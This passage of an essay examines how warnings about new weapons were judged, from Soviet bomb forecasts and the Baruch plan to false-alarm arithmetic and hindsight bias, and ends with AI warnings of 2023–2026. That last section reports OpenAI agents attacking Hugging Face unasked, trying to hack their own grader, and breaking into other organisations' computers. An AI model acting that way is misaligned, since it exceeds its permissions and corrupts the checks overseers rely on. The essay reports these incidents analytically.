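| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Up to four years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Four years late |
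| British Joint Intelligence Committee | Late 1940s | By January 1951 | 16 months late |

The industrialists' range comes from Atomic Archive, Szilard's testimony to Congress from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the intelligence estimates from Steury. There were many other estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid to late 1950s, while the Air Force got the date right, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). War on the Rocks reports that Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one.

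The scientists best predicted how long the American nuclear monopoly would last, and they had good reason to expect it to be short. According to Asterisk, many of them had met the leading Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. Groves, by contrast, had a low opinion of Soviet scientists and engineers, and of what a war-damaged economy could do.

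The CIA's forecasts got worse as its analysts learned more. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. From December 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for export to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in producing uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for so large a programme. They could equally have revised their estimate of the ore, which was wrong.

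The analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union could not work faster than the United States had. In June 1947 they believed it had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed another two years and seven months to test a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. That was only about four months after the actual Soviet test. Their estimate might have been earlier if they had allowed for Soviet spying and for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. But over the following winter they settled on 1953 as the likely date, and they were still repeating it three days before Truman announced the Soviet test (National Security Archive).

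Forecasts tended to match the policies that forecasters preferred. Groves wanted to rely on the monopoly and expected it to last for decades, while the scientists wanted international control and expected the monopoly to end soon. *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* quotes a reviewer, Gallagher, who suggests that people like Groves kept believing that Soviet progress was slow because this supported their case for competition. Truman could have suspected the scientists of the opposite bias, but they gave technical reasons that he could have had checked. The analysts who later rejected similar conclusions did so because they trusted old surveys over new evidence.

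Franck and his colleagues were right about the arms race as well. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959. But the committee thought such a race would probably lead to war, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The committee had doubted that fear of retaliation would protect anyone. Frisch and Peierls, who had recommended a counter-threat in 1940, came closer to describing how the nuclear powers would deal with one another.

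### Why a believed warning may change nothing

A simple game shows why two governments might accept everything the physicists said and still build bombs. States A and B each choose whether to build or to restrain themselves. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by building, whatever B does. If B holds back, building gets A 4 instead of 3, and if B builds, it gets A 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

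Suppose a warning convinces governments A and B that a nuclear arms race is far more dangerous than they had thought, and the payoff when both build falls from 1 to 0.5. Building is still the better choice, because a government that holds back while its rival builds gets 0. A more extreme warning could push the payoff when both build below zero, and then A would hold back if it were certain that B would build. But A would still build if it expected B to hold back, so joint restraint would remain unstable.

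A warning about the value of a monopoly has a different effect. If building alone is worth only 2, neither state gains by breaking an agreement that gives it 3, and joint restraint becomes stable. Joint building stays stable too, since a state that stops on its own still drops from 1 to 0. A's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability that B will restrain itself:

3p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/2

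State A should restrain itself only if it thinks State B is more likely than not to do the same. Fear of an arms race makes restraint a little easier to justify. If that fear lowers the payoff when both build to 0.5, the required probability of B's restraint falls from a half to a third.

The forecasts of the Soviet bomb mattered because a short monopoly is worth less than a long one. Take a period of 20 years in which the only nuclear power gets 4 a year until its rival catches up, after which each gets 1. If the monopoly lasts *T* years, the average is:

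(4T + 1 × (20 − T)) / 20

Groves's forecast of a 20-year monopoly gives an average of 4 a year, Szilard's six years give 1.9, and the four years the monopoly actually lasted give 1.6. Restraint averages 3 a year, which is better than any monopoly shorter than about 13 years. Stimson wrote that whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. On these numbers, he set the question of timing aside too quickly, because someone who believed Groves had good reason to reject any agreement.

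But even a government that believed Szilard needed to trust its rival, and inspection can reduce the trust required. Suppose inspectors have a two-thirds chance of catching a secret builder early enough for the other state to build as well. A cheat can then expect 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. The state that kept its promise can expect 2/3 instead of 0, because it will usually find out in time. The condition for restraint becomes:

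3p + 2/3 × (1 − p) > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/4

The cheater's payoff is the same as in the version without inspectors, but A needs only half as much confidence in B. The payoffs are invented, and different numbers would change these thresholds. In general, a government that fully believes a warning may still have no safe way to act on it unless it can check what its rival is doing.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch plan

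Franck's committee had already written that no country could stake its existence on another country's signature. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how to make international control reliable. Acheson's committee handed the task to a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its physicist. The result was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

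The consultants did not think that inspecting national factories would be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and operate power stations, using uranium that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible.

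The authority would spread its plants among different countries, so if the system collapsed, each of the main powers would have some on its territory and none would be helpless. In the game, this improves the outcome for a state whose rival has cheated. The transition was the difficulty, because the United States would go on making bombs until the authority existed and would hand over its weapons and factories in stages. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open itself to inspection while its rival was still armed.

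Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the outline but made it tougher. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have learned Soviet secrets early and could have backed out before giving up much. The consultants had said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, but Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto it.

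Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which countries would destroy their bombs within three months and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each government had put first the step that was most dangerous for the other side. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal its resources while the United States still had bombs, and under Gromyko's the United States would have disarmed with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

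Much of the argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side supposed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which other countries could make under any Security Council rules. On 31 December the American plan won ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet participation. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

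Historians disagree about who was to blame and whether anything could have worked. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* puts more of the responsibility on Moscow, saying that the Soviet government never showed any intention of negotiating seriously. Its best evidence is a private conversation in October 1946, in which the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even stopping American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection.

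Zaidi and Dafoe are more critical of the Americans. They think that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough to produce it. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, expected very different things from an agreement, and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. They caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

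By the time Baruch spoke, an agreement on full international control was almost certainly impossible. It would have required Stalin to let foreigners own mines and factories inside a closed police state, and nothing suggests he would have accepted this on any terms. Stimson's more modest proposal is harder to judge. Byrnes was surprised by how readily the Soviet government agreed in December 1945 to set up a United Nations commission, but joining a commission required it to give up very little. Stimson's offer to stop making bombs did not provide for inspection, so even if Stalin had accepted, Truman could not have known whether he meant it.

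Bohr's advice was the least risky to try, because Stalin already knew about the project and telling him would have given away little. It might have removed one cause of Soviet suspicion, but it would not have removed Stalin's reasons for wanting a bomb. Sobolev's remarks in 1946 don't show how Stalin would have answered in 1944.

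## How people judge warnings: experiments and the arithmetic of false alarms

The admirals who thought no civilised navy would sink merchant ships were wrong, and so were the analysts who expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953. This doesn't prove they judged badly. They had to decide before they knew the outcome, amid other warnings that turned out to be false. To judge them fairly, we need to know how often such warnings come true and the downsides of acting on one.

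### When disbelief is reasonable

Suppose experts study 1,000 possible military disasters, of which 20, or 2%, are really on the way. Warners speak up in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, so they give 18 true warnings and 98 false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that any one of these 116 warnings is right:

P(true, given a warning) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

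It is reasonable to doubt such a warning, even though the warners catch nine disasters in ten. Real disasters are so rare that the false warnings far outnumber the true ones. Changing the assumptions alters the result by very different amounts:

| Change to the example | Warnings | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| Warners catch every real disaster | 118 | 20 | 17% |
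| Warners give half as many false warnings | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| Twice as many of the disasters are real | 132 | 36 | 27% |
| Two independent warners agree | 26 | 16 | 62% |

Missing fewer disasters hardly makes a warner's alarms more credible. A second warner adds the most credibility, but only if he did not get his opinion from the first. In 1937 several British departments expected enormous casualties from bombing, but they all used the Air Staff's multiplier, so their agreement was weak evidence that the forecast was right.

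Nobody knows what share of feared military disasters are real. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand would give the same warning a less than 1% chance of being right. A colleague who starts from 2% would give it a chance 17 times higher, and neither would have made a mistake in logic.

### When a doubtful warning deserves action

A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. If a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, it pays whenever the probability of the loss, *p*, satisfies

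20p > 1, which means p > 5%

This 5% is the action threshold. Acting on all 116 warnings in the first example would cost 116 and avert losses of 360, so a recipient who ignored them all because each was probably false would be much worse off. The threshold rises if the precaution works badly. If it averts only 30% of the loss, it is worth taking only when the warning has more than a 17% chance of being right, so a 16% chance no longer justifies it.

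Each precaution has its own threshold of probability, so the same warning can justify some responses and not others. The Admiralty needed to be nearly certain that Percy Scott was right before it gave up battleships, but even a small chance of a submarine campaign would have justified developing depth charges, which would have cost much less.

Engineers who design earthquake alerts reason the same way. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* points out that an alert is useful only where the precaution costs less than the damage, so every user has to tolerate some false alerts. Even users who dislike false alerts do best with a threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage. If engineers set the threshold at that level, missed alerts become the most common result.

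The public may forgive false alarms more readily than missed disasters. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later thought the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière was justified, even though no eruption followed. Failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism.

### False alarms and tornado deaths

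False alarms cost more if they make people ignore the next warning. Suppose each one does damage worth *k* to later responses. Acting then pays only if

20p > 1 + k(1 − p)

For a warning with a 16% chance of being right, this holds as long as *k* is below about 2.5, so acting is still justified if the loss of trust is small but not if it is large.

Tornado warnings give the best evidence on how large the loss is, because researchers soon learn whether a tornado arrived and can count the dead. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) reports that 69% of American tornado warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference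 between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

Some forecasters draw the same conclusion from experience. In 2011, a year of devastating tornadoes, almost 80% of the tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. The television meteorologist James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor he had no doubt that the high false alarm rate had killed people (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

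Surveys and experiments give less consistent results. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) summarises several of them. Among 640 American undergraduates, the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for every 1% rise in the share of warnings they believed to be false. In one experiment, the effect was so small that the researchers found no evidence that cutting false alarms would significantly increase compliance. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, also disputes that false alarms make the public complacent.

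The study of deaths deserves the most weight because it measures what happened to people in real storms, but its explanation is uncertain. In telephone interviews, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms responded less to warnings, yet a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict the rate its residents perceived. If residents didn't know they were getting more false alarms, something else about those counties may have affected their behaviour. False alarms probably do some harm, but these studies contain no evidence that people stop listening to warnings altogether.

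Trust in automatic alarms is easier to lose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, and how operators who hear many false alarms react more slowly or not at all. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people detect hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when it was only 80% reliable. The sound gave no benefit at the same reliability when its errors included false alarms.

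American forecasters have one kind of warning that is rarely false, but it misses many intense tornadoes. They issue a "tornado emergency" only when they have confirmation of a tornado and expect catastrophic damage. Only 3% of these emergencies have been false, and all three false ones concerned a single thunderstorm in Arkansas in April 2022. But the emergencies covered only 55% of tornadoes in the second-highest category of intensity, and 23% of all those in the top three. The error rate is low because forecasters wait for the tornado. If Bloch and Fisher had waited for what they predicted, their warnings would have been useless.

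### Growth, motives and trust

People also misjudge warnings in ways that Bayes' rule does not justify. The best-documented error is underestimating exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in an experiment published by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. In a follow-up, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, participants did considerably better with shrinking series than with growing ones.

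Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviewed a seminal and increasingly cited study of exponential growth and called it "seriously flawed". During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test exponential growth bias on something that mattered to their participants.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the third, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. The correct answer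 was 32 times the current number, because it would double five times. Those asked to work in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated the final number directly. They also supported social distancing more, although the evidence for that effect was weaker (p = 0.024).

Other researchers found the same error in other groups. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the work with German students in November 2020 and found a similarly strong bias, even after months of news about the virus. A short lesson reduced the bias and raised approval of contact restrictions. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on graphs. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. The 122 participants in *Anticipating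 trajectories of exponential growth* came close to the right answer on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity and exponential growth looks like a straight line.

People also underestimate the benefit of slowing exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated how many cases a slower spread would prevent, and separately forecast the number of cases under fast and slow spread. Depending on the wording of the problem, 66% or 76% of participants put the benefit below the difference between their own two forecasts. Someone with this bias could accept a warning and still see too little reason to act on it.

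Yet this error explains little about the weapons cases. The British Air Staff overestimated the growth of bombing. Most officers accepted Bloch's figures for rifles. The analysts who predicted the Soviet bomb too late were wrong about uranium ore. The number of nuclear weapons doubled about nine times between 1947 and 1959, but the officials who rejected the Franck report did not dispute the size of future stockpiles.

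Motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true, seems more relevant to admirals and general staffs. Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated the growth of the coronavirus more than liberals did. Motivated reasoning could explain this, since conservatives may have disliked the restrictions more. But President Trump had also been playing down the virus, and his supporters may simply have believed him.

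Laboratory experiments can separate motives from trust, but the stakes are small. In the motivated-reasoning experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), 193 Purdue University students earned an average of $22.15 for about 70 minutes. An admiral who accepted that battleships were obsolete would have given up the basis of his career. Experiments with such small stakes can test whether a bias exists, but they cannot measure how strong it was in the Admiralty.

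### Hindsight

Readers of history misjudge warnings too, because they know what happened next. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving about 370 students at two Israeli universities short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred, though for most of them the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

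Students who did not know how the Gurkha war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the outcome. Learning an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, roughly doubling the odds.

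Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's remark that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as if they had not, but still overestimated what they would have known.

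FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference in their main test of 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may share a sample.

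The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, against 50% with no bias. The effect may be smaller in many settings. The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who looked for the bias in how researchers remember their expectations and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general it is.

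Hindsight bias therefore supports the doubts that Meyer and his colleagues raised about the "ignored" warnings on Rwanda, but it can't fully explain why past disasters look so predictable. Doubling the odds of an event with a 5% chance makes it look only about 10% likely. Much of the rest of the illusion probably comes from which warnings historians read.

### Warnings that histories leave out

In the first example, warners predicted 18 of the 20 real disasters, and 98 of their 116 warnings were false. If governments acted on half of the 18 accurate warnings and prevented nine disasters, the other 11 would still happen, and nine of those would have been predicted. A historian who starts from those 11 disasters would wrongly conclude that warners were nearly always right and that governments never listened.

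A successful warning is also hard to tell from a false alarm, since in both cases the harm does not come. Tornado researchers avoid this problem because taking shelter does not stop a tornado. When a war does not happen, nobody can be as sure whether the warning was false or helped prevent it.

The warners who appear in histories of weapons were mostly right. Bloch, Fisher and Franck are worth reading partly because so much of what they wrote came true, and nobody has compiled the equally confident warnings of their contemporaries that proved wrong. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often a minister who believed every such warning would have been right. The forecast of a knock-out blow from the air is a useful exception, because historians remember it even though it was so wrong.

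Lists of successful predictions can mislead for the same reason. In *Predicting Future War*, Zenko sorts H. G. Wells's 1901 forecasts into best and worst. One of the best is that an aeroplane would fly successfully "very probably before 1950" and go straight into military use. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Wells deserves credit for the idea, but a war ministry that planned by his date would have been decades late.

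### Scored forecasts of military technology

Researchers can avoid this selection by collecting a set of forecasts first and then scoring all of them. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) did this with 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Four to ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

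An average of 0.76 is impressive for forecasts made two or three decades ahead, but the scoring was generous. A technology counted if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, if a company offered it for sale, or if an army was using it experimentally. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. That study required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a forecast made 20 years ahead could be off by at most six years. The difference in rules may explain much of the gap.

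Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". As a result, their study can't show whether the forecasters' degree of confidence was justified. The study also has no baseline. Many of the statements, such as one that mortar rounds would have precision guidance, predicted extensions of existing work that engineers could already foresee, and someone who predicted success for every project under way might have scored nearly as well.

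The largest omission, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that appeared but that no one on the list had predicted. Forecasters could therefore get a perfect score and still miss the most important weapon of the period. Kott and Perconti also deliberately scored whether a technology existed, not what it did in war. Bloch would have done well on such a test for his rifles, and the Air Staff would have done well for its bombers, because its worst mistakes were about casualties and morale.

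In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, argued against the popular idea that a revolution in warfare was imminent, and predicted that 19 categories of military technology would advance at only a modest or moderate rate. He reviewed his forecasts one by one in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018). In a companion paper, he judged that he had been mostly right, with some errors in both directions (O'Hanlon, 2018). Apart from computers and robotics, he did not think any of the other 26 areas had seen revolutionary change.

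O'Hanlon graded his own forecasts and may have been lenient. The two exercises are also not independent, since his book supplied 33 of the statements that Kott and Perconti scored, more than any other source. But he predicted that most things would change slowly and was largely correct, and histories of famous warnings leave out forecasters like him.

The two sets suggest that a minister can often trust experts about what a weapon will be able to do in 20 years. But neither set contains warnings of harm with probabilities attached, so we can't get the base rate for Bayes' rule from them.

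### From individuals to institutions

The experiments apply most directly to people who judge the past. A historian reading about Pearl Harbor is doing much the same thing as a student reading about the Gurkhas, so we can reasonably expect some hindsight bias in both. The situation of the officials who received the warnings does not match the experiments in this way.

Tornado warnings resemble military ones only in part. A family in Alabama hears many warnings and soon learns whether each was true, but a general who read Bloch in 1899 had to wait 15 years to learn whether Bloch was right, and could not have worked out a false-alarm rate for predictions of trench warfare. Ministers who receive many warnings of foreign crises are more like the family, so it is plausible that some of them stopped listening because of false alarms, though no experiment has tested this on ministers.

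Of these explanations, motivated reasoning depends most on analogy. The German staff's rigged war game of 1912 and Groves's forecast of a long nuclear monopoly both look like wishful thinking, but Snyder's account of general staffs does not require self-deception. An officer who knew that the attack would probably fail still had reason to recommend it for the sake of prestige and promotion. We can't learn how often officers did so from experiments on what students sincerely believe.

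Institutions can also make errors that no individual in them makes. The British Ministry of Health planned for far too many air-raid casualties because it relied on the Air Staff's multiplier, and this would have happened even if none of its own officials were biased. They can also correct individuals' errors, as the MAUD committee did when it turned two refugees' memorandum into an estimate governments could use.

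## Warnings about AI from 2023 to 2026 and the response to them

Many of the people now warning about AI are building it. On 30 November 2026 the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, proposed letting the government block the training or release of dangerous models. The same day two leaders of its main rival, OpenAI, argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

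Public debate often mixes four different warnings: that AI will improve faster than most people expect, that people may lose control of it, that criminals or hostile states will misuse it, and that armies will let weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. A person can accept the first warning and still find the second far-fetched.

### Forecasts of speed

Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

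| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
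| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics, where the estimate from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted one in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

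Todd blames his own errors partly on not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread test scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. When progress is exponential, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The comparison is a little unfair to cautious forecasters. Todd published it in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. By October, results could already show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may yet prove too high. Several of the misses also probably share one cause, the unexpected continuation of the fast trend. Still, a forecast of 32% will remain too low in January, because the score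 has already reached 94%.

Most of these are forecasts rather than warnings, because they asked nobody to do anything. They matter here because people who warn of a catastrophe from AI usually also expect AI to improve quickly, and they have been right about that. How much credit this earns them depends on a second probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI soon) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

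Suppose that in early 2025 an optimist and a pessimist both put the first factor at 30%, but the optimist put the second at 1% and the pessimist at 30%. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe were then 0.3% and 9%. If the events of 2026 persuade both to raise the first factor to 90%, their estimates triple to 0.9% and 27%, and the pessimist's is still 30 times higher. Mathematics test scores cannot settle that disagreement, but they could affect it indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time for precautions and so may raise the second factor too.

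According to Todd's results, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, but they were badly wrong about what it could do.

### Loss of control

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. No company would do this alone, and none did. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement did not commit them to anything.

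President Biden responded to the warnings in 2023 by signing an executive order on AI oversight, but President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office in 2025, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but little followed. The four stages leave out the possibility that a government acts on a warning and later undoes the action.

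In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still argues that the 2023 letter's call for a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good argument about technical research, but he also writes that society needs time to decide how to use AI, and that was as true in 2023. The letter's signatories wanted companies and policymakers to use the pause partly to develop rules, which Congress has still not passed.

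On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement asking the US for help, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they said that companies were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the arms-race problem that defeated the nuclear physicists.

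The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. This made the statement easy to sign. Developing the tools first was also sensible, because a slowdown that nobody can verify would depend on trust between rivals. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to publicize that coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing that coordination before the government became involved.

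Amodei gave a stronger warning on 12 September, for two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

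That forecast includes a date, a mechanism and a scale, which is more than most of the historical warnings had. Its weakest part is its extrapolation from the incident. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence about how far such a group could spread while people tried to stop it.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

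In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to set out principles for a law. He called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole industry. The speed limit would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

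A wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model would not add much time by itself. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and gaining one year this way would take four to six generations of models. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, about a ninth of a year. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and a larger one than most people who gave warnings have made, but it is small compared with the danger he describes.

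People inside these companies have also warned their executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised within the company, and that some months later its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. By late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models could not be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Executives have the expertise to judge such warnings and the authority to act on them, so neither ignorance nor lack of power can explain a failure to respond.

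### Misuse

The warning about misuse has produced the quickest response. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. By 4 December the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications, had urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

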